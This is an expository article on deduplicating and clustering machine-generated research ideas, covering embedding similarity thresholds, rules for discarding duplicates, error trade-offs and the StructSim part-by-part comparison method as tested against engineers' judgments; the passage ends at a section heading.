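# Deduplicating and clustering machine-generated research ideas

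## Idea pools, embeddings and what counts as a duplicate

A research idea is a short text that proposes a question or a method and a way to test it, before anyone has run an experiment. Language models can write thousands of them on one topic. All the ideas a model produces for a topic form an idea pool, which usually contains many versions of the same few proposals. Deduplication removes the extra versions. Clustering sorts ideas into groups, called clusters, that each cover one research direction, whether or not the ideas repeat each other. Researchers use both to save effort, because an expert needs time to read each idea and testing one takes much longer.

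### From thousands of ideas to a few experiments

The usual procedure is to generate many ideas, remove the duplicates, rank the rest and test a few. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) illustrates the early steps. It compared a language model's ideas with those of researchers in natural language processing. For each of seven topics, its system prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from mid-2024, for 4,000 "seed ideas", each with a title, problem, motivation, proposed method and experiment plan in a few paragraphs. Keeping the seeds short let the system explore more ideas for the same amount of generated text. The prompt also listed the titles of all earlier ideas and instructed the model not to repeat them. Even so, only about 200 of the 4,000 remained after deduplication, and the system expanded only those into full proposals.

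The model then ranked the proposals by comparing them two at a time in a Swiss-system tournament, where each entrant meets others with a similar score. Five rounds over 200 proposals take only about 500 comparisons, but the judgments are noisy. Given one accepted and one rejected conference paper, the same model picked the accepted one 71.4% of the time.

Costs rose once people were involved. An expert review took 32 minutes on average and paid $25, and each idea received two to four reviews. In a follow-up experiment, reported in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) paid 43 researchers to carry out one idea each. The work took 103 hours on average, at $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus. That comes to about $2,660 per idea before computing costs, roughly a hundred times the price of one review. Reviewing the proposals could not replace carrying them out, because the machine-written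 ideas lost 1.9 points on a ten-point scale of effectiveness between the review of the proposal and the review of the finished project, while the human ideas' scores barely changed.

When software runs the experiments, testing ideas takes computing time. In *DeepScientist*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran an automated system on three machine-learning problems for a month. It generated about 5,000 ideas, and a language model scored each one for usefulness, quality and exploration value. The system then tested about 1,100, of which 21 led to progress. This took 20,000 hours of graphics-processor (GPU) time, and Weng and colleagues estimate that testing every idea would have taken more than 100,000. With so few successes, some filter is necessary. When they tested 100 randomly chosen ideas per problem instead, practically none worked.

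Smaller projects have run into the same problem. In a pilot run, *CodeScientist* (2025) generated and executed 100 ideas without human input. The run yielded two candidate discoveries, and the paper reports that ideas were often duplicates. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) tried only about ten ideas per starting paper and describes large-scale testing as out of reach for many academic laboratories. Short experiments help only partly. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) capped each training run at 25 minutes for one of its two tasks, but a batch for that task held 80 ideas, so a single batch could still take about 33 hours of training time.

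### Embeddings and cosine similarity

Finding duplicates means comparing ideas in pairs. A pool of *n* ideas has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is just under eight million for 4,000 ideas. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) reduced the computation needed to compare sentences. BERT, the standard language model of the time, had to process both sentences of a pair together, so finding the closest pair among 10,000 sentences took about 50 million passes and 65 hours. Sentence-BERT processes each sentence once and turns it into a fixed-length list of numbers. This took about five seconds for all 10,000 sentences, and comparing the lists took a hundredth of a second.

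An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text. A model is trained to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. Reimers and Gurevych trained their model on about a million pairs of general English sentences that people had labelled by whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Si, Yang and Hashimoto used a later model of the same family, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which produces 384 numbers per text, according to the page for Qualcomm's *MiniLM-v2*.

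The standard way to compare two embeddings is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. The bottom multiplies their lengths. Suppose a toy model gives three ideas these embeddings: A = (2, 1, 2), B = (1, 2, 2) and C = (2, −2, 1). Each has length 3, because the squares of its numbers sum to 9.

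- A and B: (2 + 2 + 4) / 9 = 0.89
- A and C: (4 − 2 + 2) / 9 = 0.44
- B and C: (2 − 4 + 2) / 9 = 0

A cosine similarity of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are at right angles. If the similarity threshold is 0.8, ideas with a similarity above 0.8 count as duplicates, so A and B are duplicates and C is a separate idea. Doubling every number in A would not change its similarity to B or C, because only direction matters.

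The calculation takes almost no compute once the embeddings exist. *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025) applies it to scientists' requests for time on a neutron-scattering instrument. Across two application rounds, the most similar pair was a proposal and its revised resubmission. The paper suggests using a threshold only to flag pairs. A language model would then summarise how the two proposals agree and differ, and a human expert would check.

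A similarity threshold is meaningful only for the embedding model and kind of text for which it was chosen. Cosine similarities between ordinary texts don't spread evenly from 0 to 1, so a score of 0.8 doesn't mean "80% the same". Aguilar Martín (2026), in *Do Embedding-Map Distances Guide LLM Ideation?*, found a median similarity of 0.41 between the descriptions of two computer games, where two random directions would score about 0. SPECTER2, which is trained using citations between papers, gives AI and machine-learning texts scores in a much narrower range, from 0.91 to 0.98, so *HindSight* (2026) sets its matching threshold at 0.96. With SPECTER2, a threshold of 0.8 would count nearly every pair of AI papers as duplicates.

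Reimers and Gurevych tested their embedding method on arguments from online debates about subjects such as gun control, where two arguments count as similar only if they make similar claims and give similar reasons. On a debate topic absent from training, the embeddings' rank correlation with human ratings was about 0.07 lower than BERT's when it processed each pair together. Research ideas look much like this harder case, because two of them can share an aim and a vocabulary but rest on different reasoning.

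### Levels of sameness

Take four invented ideas for getting a more accurate image classifier out of photographs from the web, some of which carry wrong labels.

1. Train two copies of an image classifier from different random seeds, drop the training images on which they disagree, and retrain on the rest.
2. Fit a pair of identical networks from different starting weights. Discard every picture that they classify differently, then fit a final network to what remains.
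3. Have three existing vision models label each training image, throw out the images whose labels they dispute, and retrain on what is left.
4. Train two copies of an image classifier from different random seeds, keep only the training images on which they disagree, and retrain on those.

An idea's mechanism is how it is supposed to work, as opposed to its goal, wording or implementation details. In ideas 1 to 3, disagreement is a sign of a wrong label, and removing the image cleans the data, whereas in idea 4 it is a sign of a difficult image, and the classifier is supposed to learn more from such images.

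| Compared with idea 1 | Wording | Implementation | Mechanism | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea 2 | Different | Same | Same | Same |
| Idea 3 | Different | Different | Same | Same |
| Idea 4 | Nearly the same | Same two copies, opposite selection | Different | Same |

"Duplicate" has a definite meaning only once we specify the level of comparison. By exact wording, there are four distinct ideas here. There are three by implementation, since ideas 1 and 2 describe the same program, two by mechanism, and one by goal. Idea 4 is difficult for any method that works from text, because it differs from idea 1 by only a few words but recommends the opposite.

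*StructSim* (Yang, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) separates purpose, mechanism and implementation in much the same way, using examples of how to wash clothes in less water. Cleaning with pressurised carbon dioxide and cleaning with near-critical water share a mechanism, a pressurised fluid, but differ in implementation. Two other ideas both use microbubbles but differ in mechanism. In one, the bubbles stick to the dirt and float it away. In the other, ultrasound shakes the bubbles until they knock the dirt loose. *StructSim* also distinguishes an idea's core part from its supporting parts. If a machine cleans with ultrasound and then dries with blown air, the drying step is a supporting part, so another machine that dries the same way is little evidence that the two ideas are the same.

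Real pools contain harder cases, such as two seed ideas from the 2024 experiment titled "Quantum Superposition Confidence Prompting" and "Quantum Superposition Prompting". Both ask a language model to keep several possible answers open at once and estimate its uncertainty from how much those answers vary. One uses a panel of imaginary experts who each state a confidence. The other gives each interpretation an "amplitude" and follows up with prompts styled as measurements. Their cosine similarity was 0.77, just under the threshold of 0.8, so they counted as two ideas. They might well count as one if duplicates were defined by mechanism, but they would still be two if defined by implementation, because a programmer would have to build different things.

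Comparing ideas by mechanism is often natural when choosing experiments, but it can be too coarse. In Si and colleagues' 2026 experiments, one model found that a simpler training rule beat the standard one on a mathematics task. It spent the later rounds on variants of that rule, and tuning the settings brought accuracy to 69.4%, compared with a baseline of 48.0%. A filter that allowed only one idea per mechanism would have discarded the winning variant.

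### False merges and missed duplicates

Deduplication can go wrong in two ways. A false merge treats two distinct ideas as one, so one of them is lost. A missed duplicate leaves two versions of one idea in the pool, so someone spends effort on both. Lowering the similarity threshold produces more false merges and fewer missed duplicates, and raising it does the opposite.

Missed duplicates waste reviewers' time and experiment funding. At the rates in the two studies by Si and colleagues, a repeated idea costs $50 to $100 in reviews, and about $2,660 more if it reaches a human-run test. In the *DeepScientist* project, a test used about 18 GPU hours on average. This waste is visible, because a reviewer who reads the same proposal twice can report it. Repeating a test can also be useful. Experts who examined 300 failed trials from *DeepScientist* attributed about 60% of the failures to implementation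 errors, so a second attempt at the same idea sometimes has a real chance of working.

A false merge removes a distinct idea before anyone reads it, so the people who would have used the result never learn what they lost. No later step can reveal the mistake, so someone has to check a sample of the discarded ideas. One false merge rarely matters much, since only about one in fifty of the ideas that Weng and colleagues tested succeeded. But a strict filter makes many decisions. If it cut a pool from 4,000 ideas to 200, and just 5% of the 3,800 deletions were false merges, it would remove 190 distinct ideas, almost as many as it kept.

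Removing duplicates among short seeds saves the work of expanding the duplicates. But it adds to the risk of mistaking distinct ideas for duplicates, because the details that might tell them apart haven't been written yet.

### Duplication, novelty and diversity

Checking whether an idea repeats published work requires a literature search, separate from comparing the ideas in a pool with each other. Si and colleagues ran this search after expansion. Their system retrieved the ten most relevant papers for each proposal, asked the language model to compare them with the proposal one by one, and dropped the proposal if any paper was equivalent. This check and a feasibility check together removed only about 1% of the proposals. *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (2025) describes a similar two-stage search, in which embeddings narrow the collection of papers and a language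 model then reorders the shortlist by relevance. Unlike duplication within a pool, duplication of published work depends on a cutoff date. Reviewers in the 2024 experiment had to treat everything online before July 2024 as existing work.

Whether the ideas in a pool duplicate published work is a separate question from whether they duplicate one another. A pool might contain fifty versions of one new idea, or fifty distinct ideas that are all already in print. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares machine-written proposals with earlier papers separately on problem, motivation, approach and research plan. The proposals repeated the earlier literature less than human papers from 2026 did, and most of the difference was in the approach and research plan. This comparison only tests novelty against the literature, so the proposals could still be near-copies of one another.

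Diversity is a property of the whole pool. Ten proposals for cleaning training data, each with a different filter, may include no duplicate implementations and still leave out every other approach to the problem. The diversity score of Yang and colleagues accounts for this by measuring a set's coverage of concepts. If three ideas touch the same concept with strengths of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2, the concept adds 0.8 to the total, not 1.7, so another similar idea adds little or nothing.

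A pool can also lose variety because the model generates fewer kinds of idea. When Si and colleagues trained an idea-writing model using experimental results as the reward, its average score rose but its best score did not. The model had converged on a few ideas that were easy to implement, and removing duplicates afterwards would not have restored the kinds it had stopped proposing.

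## Removing duplicates with a similarity threshold

In their 2024 experiment, Si and colleagues treated two seed ideas as duplicates if their cosine similarity was above 0.8. Later projects have reused their embedding model and threshold, sometimes with a different rule for which ideas to discard. That rule can affect how many ideas remain as much as the threshold does.

### From 4,000 seed ideas to 200

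Si and colleagues took several steps to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet vary its ideas. Each prompt included the list of earlier titles, but this was a weak safeguard against duplicates because a model can easily put a new title on an old idea. Each prompt also included example ideas that they had summarised from published papers. Half of the time, the system added the titles and abstracts of ten papers, picked at random from the 20 it ranked highest for the topic.

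A laptop can compare all 7,998,000 pairs of ideas on a topic in seconds, but one person checking them by hand at ten seconds a pair would need about 22,000 hours. People can therefore only check a sample. Si and colleagues chose the similarity threshold of 0.8 by manual inspection and don't give an error rate for it.

The 200 ideas left after removing duplicates were about 5% of the seed ideas. Si and colleagues also went through the ideas in the order the model had written them and measured the share of each new batch that didn't repeat an earlier idea. Averaged over the seven topics, that share kept falling, and the running total of non-duplicates levelled off. They concluded that asking for more ideas mostly produces more repeats. If so, a pipeline can gain only so much by generating a huge pool and picking the best.

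### What a threshold of 0.8 separates

Si and colleagues print three randomly sampled seed ideas, each with its nearest neighbour (the idea with the most similar embedding). All six propose ways to prompt a language model to express how sure it is of an answer.

| Similarity | Sampled idea | Nearest neighbour | Result at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | Adaptive Precision Boundary Probing | Contextual Confidence Oscillation | Two ideas |
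| 0.77 | Quantum Superposition Confidence Prompting | Quantum Superposition Prompting | Two ideas |
| 0.81 | Fractal Uncertainty Decomposition | Semantic Fractal Decomposition | Duplicates |

The two ideas in the pair at 0.70 are clearly different, and testing one would provide little evidence about whether the other works. In Adaptive Precision Boundary Probing, the model starts with a rough confidence interval, then narrows or widens it until the precision suits the question. In Contextual Confidence Oscillation, the model reports its confidence at checkpoints during its reasoning so that a researcher can look for sudden drops.

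The pair at 0.81 looks like a fair match because both ideas use the same mechanism. They split a question into smaller parts, ask for a confidence estimate at each level, and combine the estimates. By implementation they are two ideas, because one stops splitting a part once the model is confident about it, while the other stops when the model finds no meaningful way to split further. They also use different formulas to combine the estimates.

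The two ideas in the quantum pair described earlier also arguably share a mechanism, but their similarity is below 0.8, only 0.04 lower than the fractal pair's. Judging by these examples, a threshold of 0.8 catches close restatements but misses some pairs that a reader comparing mechanisms would merge. These examples are very weak evidence about false merges, because only pairs above 0.8 can be falsely merged, and only one of the three is above it.

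The three scores are also hard to reconcile with the overall result. If only 5% of the seeds survived, at least 95% must have had a neighbour above 0.8, but two of the three sampled seeds had none. If the uncertainty topic had the average survival rate, a random sample of three would include at least two such seeds less than 1% of the time. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, but the examples may have come from a smaller pool, or the model may have repeated itself much less on this topic than on the others.

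### Three rules for discarding ideas

A threshold settles which pairs count as similar. It doesn't settle which ideas to discard, and there are at least three reasonable rules.

- Any-earlier: discard an idea if it is similar to any idea generated before it, including those already discarded.
- Any-kept: discard an idea if it is similar to any idea kept so far.
- Linked groups: draw a link between every similar pair, treat all the ideas that a chain of links connects as one group, and keep one idea from each group. Graph theorists call these groups connected components.

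The rules give different results when similarity forms a chain. Suppose idea A is to remove training images that probably have wrong labels, idea C is to pay people to relabel difficult images, and idea B is to do some of each. B resembles both A (similarity 0.83) and C (0.84), but A and C have little in common (0.60).

Suppose the similarity between ideas A and B and between B and C is above the threshold, but the similarity between A and C is below it. If the model writes them in the order A, B, C, the any-earlier rule discards B because of A, then discards C because of B. Only A is left, although C is not a duplicate of A. The any-kept rule also discards B, but it keeps C because it compares C only with A. The linked-groups rule puts all three in one group and keeps one idea.

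| Order of generation | Any-earlier keeps | Any-kept keeps | Linked groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A | A and C | One group |
| A, C, B | A and C | A and C | One group |
| B, A, C | B | B | One group |

The any-earlier and any-kept rules depend on the order of the ideas, so shuffling a pool can change which ideas are kept and how many. The linked-groups rule finds the same groups in any order, but it is the most prone to chaining. If two ideas each have a similarity of 0.8 to a third, their similarity to each other can be as low as 2 × 0.8² − 1 = 0.28. With two ideas in between, the similarity between the ends of the chain can be negative.

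Only the any-kept rule ensures that every discarded idea has a similar idea in the final pool. If the similarity scores accurately measure how similar the ideas are, this rule is the least likely of the three to lose a whole line of research. It also needs fewer comparisons. With 200 survivors, each new idea is compared with at most 200 others instead of up to 3,999.

For their curve, Si and colleagues used the any-earlier rule, counting an idea as a duplicate if it scored above 0.8 with any previously generated idea on the topic. Their description of the filter itself mentions only pairwise similarities and the threshold, which would fit any of the three rules. An idea that isn't similar to any earlier idea isn't similar to any earlier kept idea either, so for a given order the any-kept rule keeps every idea that the any-earlier rule keeps, and possibly more. If the figure of 200 came from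 the any-earlier rule, the any-kept rule would have kept at least 200 ideas.

*Enhancing Research Idea Generation through Combinatorial Innovation and Multi-Agent Iterative Search Strategies* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) uses an even stricter definition, in which an idea is unique only if no other idea in the pool, earlier or later, is similar enough to it to reach the threshold. By that definition, none of A, B and C is unique, and ten copies of one proposal count as zero instead of one. This is useful for measuring how much of a pool is free of repetition, but it understates the number of distinct ideas.

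### How small errors add up

The any-earlier rule also becomes more likely to remove distinct ideas as the pool grows, because each new idea has to pass more comparisons than the last. Suppose a distinct idea has a 0.1% chance of a false match with each earlier idea, and the matches are independent. Its chance of surviving *n* comparisons is 0.999ⁿ, which is about 0.82 after 200 comparisons and about 0.018 after 4,000. The rule would almost certainly remove a distinct idea that late in the run.

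Part of the falling curve could therefore come from the rule. To show how large this effect could be, the table lists roughly how many of a model's 4,000 distinct ideas the rule would keep on average, still assuming independent false matches.

| Chance of a false match per pair | Any-earlier | Any-kept | Linked groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 980 | 1,600 | 77 |
| 0.5% | 200 | 610 | 1 |

With a false-match rate of 0.5%, the any-earlier rule would reduce 4,000 distinct ideas to about 200, the number that Si and colleagues found. The curve would also flatten, with the same expected shape as if a model could produce only 200 ideas, all equally likely, and the filter made no mistakes. This is because two ideas from such a model match with probability 1 in 200, or 0.5%. The any-earlier curve therefore can't show whether the model has run out of ideas or the filter makes occasional mistakes.

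Running both rules on the same pool would help to tell these explanations apart. If the model has 200 distinct ideas and the filter is accurate, the any-earlier and any-kept rules will both leave 200. If chance matches are causing the removals, the any-kept rule will leave about three times as many. Si and colleagues released their system's code, so other researchers could make this comparison on a new pool.

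Checking random pairs would be a poor way to find false matches. At a false-match rate of 0.1%, about 8,000 of the eight million pairs would be wrongly matched, but a random sample of 300 would contain only 0.3 of them on average. It would be more informative to check pairs that score just above the threshold, where false merges should be most common.

Independence is a strong assumption. Some ideas use generic wording and resemble hundreds of others, while some are unusual and resemble none. If half of the ideas had a 0.2% chance of a false match per pair and the other half had no chance, the average would still be 0.1%, but about half of the distinct ideas would survive 4,000 comparisons, compared with 2% in the simple case. Almost all the ideas lost would be those with generic wording, regardless of merit.

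The fractal pair shows that the model did restate its own ideas, even with the earlier titles in its prompt. The false-match rates in the table are hypothetical, so this arithmetic doesn't establish how many of the matches were false. The 200 is best read as the number of ideas that didn't resemble an earlier one, and the number of distinct ideas in the pool may be much higher.

*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) measured how well a growing set of AI-written product ideas covered the ideas that people had proposed. Coverage was still improving at 1,000 ideas. This doesn't contradict the 2024 curve, because product ideas aren't research ideas and a set can cover more ground while also repeating itself. It does suggest that a falling share of non-duplicates is a poor reason on its own to stop generating.

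### Pool size and newer models

The share of ideas that survives deduplication means little without the pool size, because each extra idea adds comparisons that could reveal a duplicate. Gupta and Pruthi (*All That Glitters is Not Novel*, 2025) ran the released code with the same Claude model on 12 other topics. They generated 500 ideas per topic, of which 138 were unique. Chen and Zhang tested the same method with the DeepSeek-V3 model on only 75 ideas.

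| Study | Model | Ideas in pool | Distinct | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Zhang | DeepSeek-V3 | 75 | 51 | 68% |
| Gupta and Pruthi | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 500 | 138 | 28% |
| Si and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4,000 | 200 | 5% |

The pool sizes alone could produce most of the difference between the percentages for DeepSeek-V3 and Claude, so the percentages don't show that DeepSeek-V3 was far more inventive. Chen and Zhang also used the strictest counting rule, which lowers their figure. The two Claude results are easier to compare with each other. Pools eight times as large yielded less than one and a half times as many distinct ideas, although the topics differed. Either real repetition or accumulating false matches would produce this pattern.

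The simple model of independent false matches doesn't fit the two Claude results perfectly. A constant match rate that left 138 of the first 500 ideas would leave about 143 of 4,000, but 200 remained. The topics may explain the gap. Or ideas may vary in how easily they match, so that a few unusual ones keep getting through.

Comparisons between methods are fairer when each produces the same number of ideas, because a method can otherwise look more diverse merely by producing fewer. *Exploring Design of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogues for Research Ideation* (2025) used MiniLM embeddings and the threshold of 0.8 to compare ten ways of having language-model agents discuss ideas. Each arrangement produced 100 ideas on each of the seven topics from the 2024 experiment, for a total of 7,000 across all ten.

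Chen and Zhang also compared methods that started from the same initial ideas. On their strict count, 68% of the ideas from the 2024 method were unique, compared with 87% for NOVA and 90% for their own system. NOVA plans its literature searches before each round of ideas. Chen and Zhang's system gives several agents the research backgrounds of a real paper's authors and has them revise one another's ideas. The results suggest that the share of unique ideas depends on how a pipeline searches and prompts, not only on the underlying model.

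These reruns mostly use models from 2024, including OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which generated the 7,000 dialogue ideas. No one appears to have published a repeat with 4,000 ideas per topic from a leading 2025 or 2026 model. The 5% figure comes from one model, now more than two years old, with one prompt and one filter, so a pipeline built on a current model would need its own measurement.

### Embedding model, threshold and wording

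Small changes in a threshold can have large effects, especially when an embedding model gives most texts similar scores. *HindSight*, which checks whether machine-written ideas match later papers, compared a system that retrieves literature with a simpler baseline. The retrieval system scored higher at every threshold, but the size of its lead varied. At thresholds up to 0.93, almost every idea matched some paper, and the retrieval system's average score was only 1.1 times the baseline's. At 0.965, it was 3.8 times the baseline's.

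The right threshold also depends on what a match is supposed to mean. Chen and Zhang used all-MiniLM-L6-v2 with a threshold of 0.8 to find duplicates within a pool, and 0.5 to find overlap between an idea and the abstract of a published paper. At 0.5, only 7% of the ideas from the 2024 method and 13% of those from their own system counted as novel. If they had used 0.8 for the papers as well, an idea and an abstract with a similarity of 0.7 would not have counted as a match.

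Shared wording raises similarity even when the proposals differ. The seed ideas in the 2024 experiment all followed one template and share stock phrases. Si and colleagues print six of them in full. Five of the six describe what existing approaches "typically" do, and five begin the experiment plan with "We will evaluate". Ideas on the same topic also share wording because each has to mention the topic.

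A simplified model shows how much this can matter. Suppose each embedding is the sum of a shared part, identical for every idea on the topic, and a specific part. Let the shared part have length *s* and the specific part length *d*, and suppose the specific parts are at right angles to one another and to the shared part. Then any two ideas have the similarity

cos = s² / (s² + d²)

If two proposals have nothing specific in common, and the shared and specific parts of their embeddings are equally long, their similarity is 0.5. If the shared part is twice as long as the specific part, the similarity is 0.8, which is already the threshold. Real embeddings don't divide this neatly, but a larger shared part still raises the similarity. Subtracting the pool's average embedding from each idea's embedding before comparing them would remove most of the shared part here, but it would also require a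 new threshold.

The effect of text length depends on what the extra text contains. More detail about the mechanism helps to separate ideas, while a long experiment plan full of familiar datasets and baselines adds text that many ideas share. Extra length can also obscure a short but decisive difference, such as whether to keep or drop the images on which two classifiers disagree.

One remedy is to embed only part of the text. Gupta and Pruthi embedded titles when they analysed the similarity of research documents, because differences in document structure would have confounded a comparison of full texts. Embedding titles avoids the template but discards almost all of the content, and a model that uses a fashionable metaphor can give different proposals nearly the same title. For seed ideas, embedding only the proposed-method field would be a reasonable compromise, since that field contains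 the mechanism.

Changing the threshold can't fix every error. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Large Language Models for Scientific Novelty Detection*, show that with an embedding model from the BGE family, two wordings of the same idea can score as less similar than two distinct ideas. If the two wordings score 0.75 and the distinct ideas score 0.82, any threshold below 0.75 catches the duplicate but also merges the distinct ideas. A threshold of 0.82 or higher keeps the distinct ideas separate but misses the duplicate, and a threshold in between makes both mistakes.

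Some researchers avoid thresholds by averaging. Kumar, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Unlock Novel Scientific Research Ideas?*, measure distinctness as the average of 1 minus the cosine similarity over all pairs of ideas, using BERT embeddings. This average can be used to compare two pools, but it doesn't show which ideas to remove, and it changes little when ideas are repeated. For example, ten ideas that all have a similarity of 0.4 to one another have a distinctness of 0.60. Adding nine exact copies of each makes 90% of the pool redundant but lowers its distinctness only to 0.55.

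## Whether embedding similarity agrees with expert judgment

A similarity threshold works well only if experts would also judge the pairs above it to be the same idea. Embedding similarity mostly matches expert judgment on broad differences, such as whether two ideas address the same problem. It often differs from expert judgment when two ideas use similar words but work differently, or use different words but work the same way. No study appears to have measured how often these mismatches cause false merges among research ideas at a threshold of 0.8.

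In the most detailed comparison, Yang and colleagues tested ordinary embeddings and StructSim, their method for comparing ideas part by part, against the judgments of 12 engineers.

### How StructSim compares two ideas

The laundry examples show the two errors that StructSim should avoid. An embedding may score the two microbubble ideas as similar because they share equipment and vocabulary, although their mechanisms differ. That would cause a false merge. It may also score the two pressurised-fluid ideas too low because the texts name different substances, which would cause a missed duplicate.

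Shared supporting parts can also make different ideas look alike. Two ideas might both use a mist chamber, control its humidity and remove the residue. If one removes the dirt mechanically and the other breaks it down chemically, their core mechanisms differ despite the shared text.

StructSim handles these cases in four steps.

1. A language model, GPT-5.5, splits each idea into parts and marks one purpose and one mechanism as core.
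2. The model lists the purposes, mechanisms and implementations of these parts. It writes each mechanism twice, once in the idea's own terms and once with general words, such as "medium" or "energy source", in place of specific things.
3. An embedding model turns these short descriptions into vectors, and a clustering algorithm groups similar ones within each layer. Purposes are therefore only ever grouped with purposes, and mechanisms with mechanisms. Each group represents one concept.
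4. StructSim compares two ideas by the concepts they contain, with more weight on core items and on mechanisms.

A description can belong partly to several concepts, for example 75% to one, 20% to a second and 5% to a third. Two descriptions count as similar if they belong to the same concepts in similar proportions, even if they share no words.

To compare two ideas, StructSim finds the best match in the second idea for each item in the first, does the same in the other direction, and averages the results within each layer. It then combines the layers:

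similarity = 0.2 × purpose + 0.4 × mechanism + 0.3 × implementation + 0.1 × links

The links record which mechanism serves which purpose and which implementation carries out which mechanism. Within a layer, a core item counts 1.25 times as much as a non-core item.

Suppose two ideas have the same purpose (1.0), very similar mechanisms (0.9), different implementations (0.2) and few shared links (0.3). Their similarity is 0.20 + 0.36 + 0.06 + 0.03 = 0.65. If instead the mechanisms differ (0.2) and the implementations are very similar (0.9), it is 0.20 + 0.08 + 0.27 + 0.03 = 0.58. Similar mechanisms therefore raise the score only slightly more than similar implementations do. Much of StructSim's advantage probably comes from earlier steps, where the language model replaces the original wording with short descriptions, so that the method can compare purpose with purpose and mechanism with mechanism.

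The language model processes each idea once, so a pool of 4,000 ideas takes 4,000 calls, while asking a model about every pair would take about eight million. Comparing two ideas then takes only arithmetic, and the same descriptions always give the same score.

Comparing ideas by their embeddings is older than current language models. *Accelerating Innovation Through Analogy Mining* (2017) gave each product idea one vector for its purpose and another for its mechanism. Users could search for products with the same purpose but a different mechanism, which a single embedding per idea can't support.

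### Which of two variants is closer

Yang and colleagues used four design problems: a portable exercise device for travellers, a way to prevent accidents among people who text while walking, a measuring cup for blind people, and a device that saves energy at home. GPT-5.2 wrote 100 ideas for each. The 12 participants had at least three years of engineering experience, and three of them worked on each problem.

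For the pairwise similarity test, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote two variants of each of 60 ideas per problem. The engineers read each original with its two variants and chose the more similar variant, or neither. In 233 of the 240 cases, a majority chose the same variant. The table shows how often each method's choice matched the majority's.

| Method | Agreement with the engineers |
|---|---|
| StructSim | 87.1% |
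| text-embedding-3-small, full text plus a summary of how the idea works | 56.2% |
| text-embedding-3-small, full text | 52.4% |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2, full text plus summary | 52.4% |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2, full text | 51.1% |

The paper reports a 31% improvement, meaning that StructSim scored 31 percentage points higher than the best embedding method. The first embedding model in the table is from OpenAI. The second, which Si and colleagues used for deduplication, scores no better than guessing. Guessing would score 50% on average, with a margin of error of about six points for 233 cases.

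The way the variants were worded explains much of the result, so these figures may not apply to ordinary pools. If they did, embeddings would be useless for deduplication.

### The effect of wording

Yang and colleagues wanted the right answer to depend on each variant's content, not its phrasing. When a variant was meant to keep a feature of the original, such as its implementation, Opus 4.8 had to describe that feature in very different words. When a variant was meant to change the feature, the model had to reuse the original's vocabulary and sentence structure.

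These instructions often made the wrong variant sound more like the original. In one type of test, the closer variant kept the original's mechanism and implementation but used new words, while the other kept only the mechanism but sounded like the original. In other types, the wording favoured the right variant or neither.

The next table covers the 212 cases in which the engineers' majority choice matched the intended answer. The "wording favours" column is inferred from the instructions, assuming Opus 4.8 followed them. The embedding results use text-embedding-3-small on the full text.

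| Closer variant keeps | Other variant keeps | Wording favours | Cases | Embedding | StructSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism and supporting parts | Mechanism | Wrong variant | 37 | 5% | 81% |
| Mechanism and implementation | Mechanism | Wrong variant | 35 | 3% | 69% |
| Mechanism and implementation | Neither | Wrong variant | 40 | 60% | 85% |
| Mechanism | Supporting parts | Right variant | 33 | 79% | 97% |
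| Mechanism | Implementation | Right variant | 31 | 81% | 94% |
| Mechanism | Neither | Neither variant | 36 | 94% | 92% |

The embedding picked the right variant in only 27 of 112 cases (24%) when the wording favoured the wrong one, compared with 80% of cases when the wording favoured the right one. In the last row, where both variants echoed the original's wording but only one kept its mechanism, the embedding was right 94% of the time, slightly more often than StructSim. Embeddings can therefore detect a change of mechanism, at least when the wording doesn't favour the wrong variant.

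The very low scores in the first two rows would matter for a filter that defines duplicates by implementation, but they matter little for one that defines them by mechanism, because both variants keep the original's mechanism and should count as duplicates.

The third row is more worrying. One variant nearly duplicated the original idea in new words, and the other presented a different idea in familiar words. In 40% of cases, the embedding scored the different idea as closer to the original, an error that no threshold can correct.

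The 51% figure is probably too pessimistic for ordinary use, because real idea pools aren't written to mislead embeddings. But templates and stock phrases give distinct ideas similar wording, and a model may restate an old idea in new terms. The agreement rate for a real pool depends on how common these cases are. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their controlled variants don't capture all the variation in natural sets of ideas. The test may also favour StructSim, because it varies the same features that StructSim extracts.

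### Choosing ideas that add something new

The other experiment used the ideas in their original wording. For each problem, Yang and colleagues treated 40 ideas as an existing collection and had StructSim and an embedding method each choose 10 of the other 60 to add. StructSim chose the ideas that added most to the collection's coverage of concepts. The embedding method repeatedly chose the idea whose nearest neighbour in the collection was furthest away.

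The engineers read the 40 existing ideas and sorted them into groups. They then rated how novel each chosen idea was compared with that collection, from 1 to 5. Excluding ideas that both methods chose, StructSim's choices averaged 3.37 and the embedding method's averaged 2.12. The engineers' ratings were consistent with one another (reliability of 0.88, where 1 is perfect).

This is better evidence of a practical problem than the test with reworded variants. The embedding method picked the ideas whose embeddings were farthest from anything in the collection, but the engineers rated them low for novelty. If embedding distance matched the engineers' sense of similarity, those ideas should have seemed among the newest. This may be because searching for the most distant embeddings favours texts with unusual wording.

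The engineers rated only ideas that one of the methods had chosen, so the experiment can't show whether the embedding method did better than picking at random. It also doesn't test a similarity threshold. An embedding might be poor at finding the most novel ideas in a pool but still be good at catching close restatements.

### Classifiers trained on human labels

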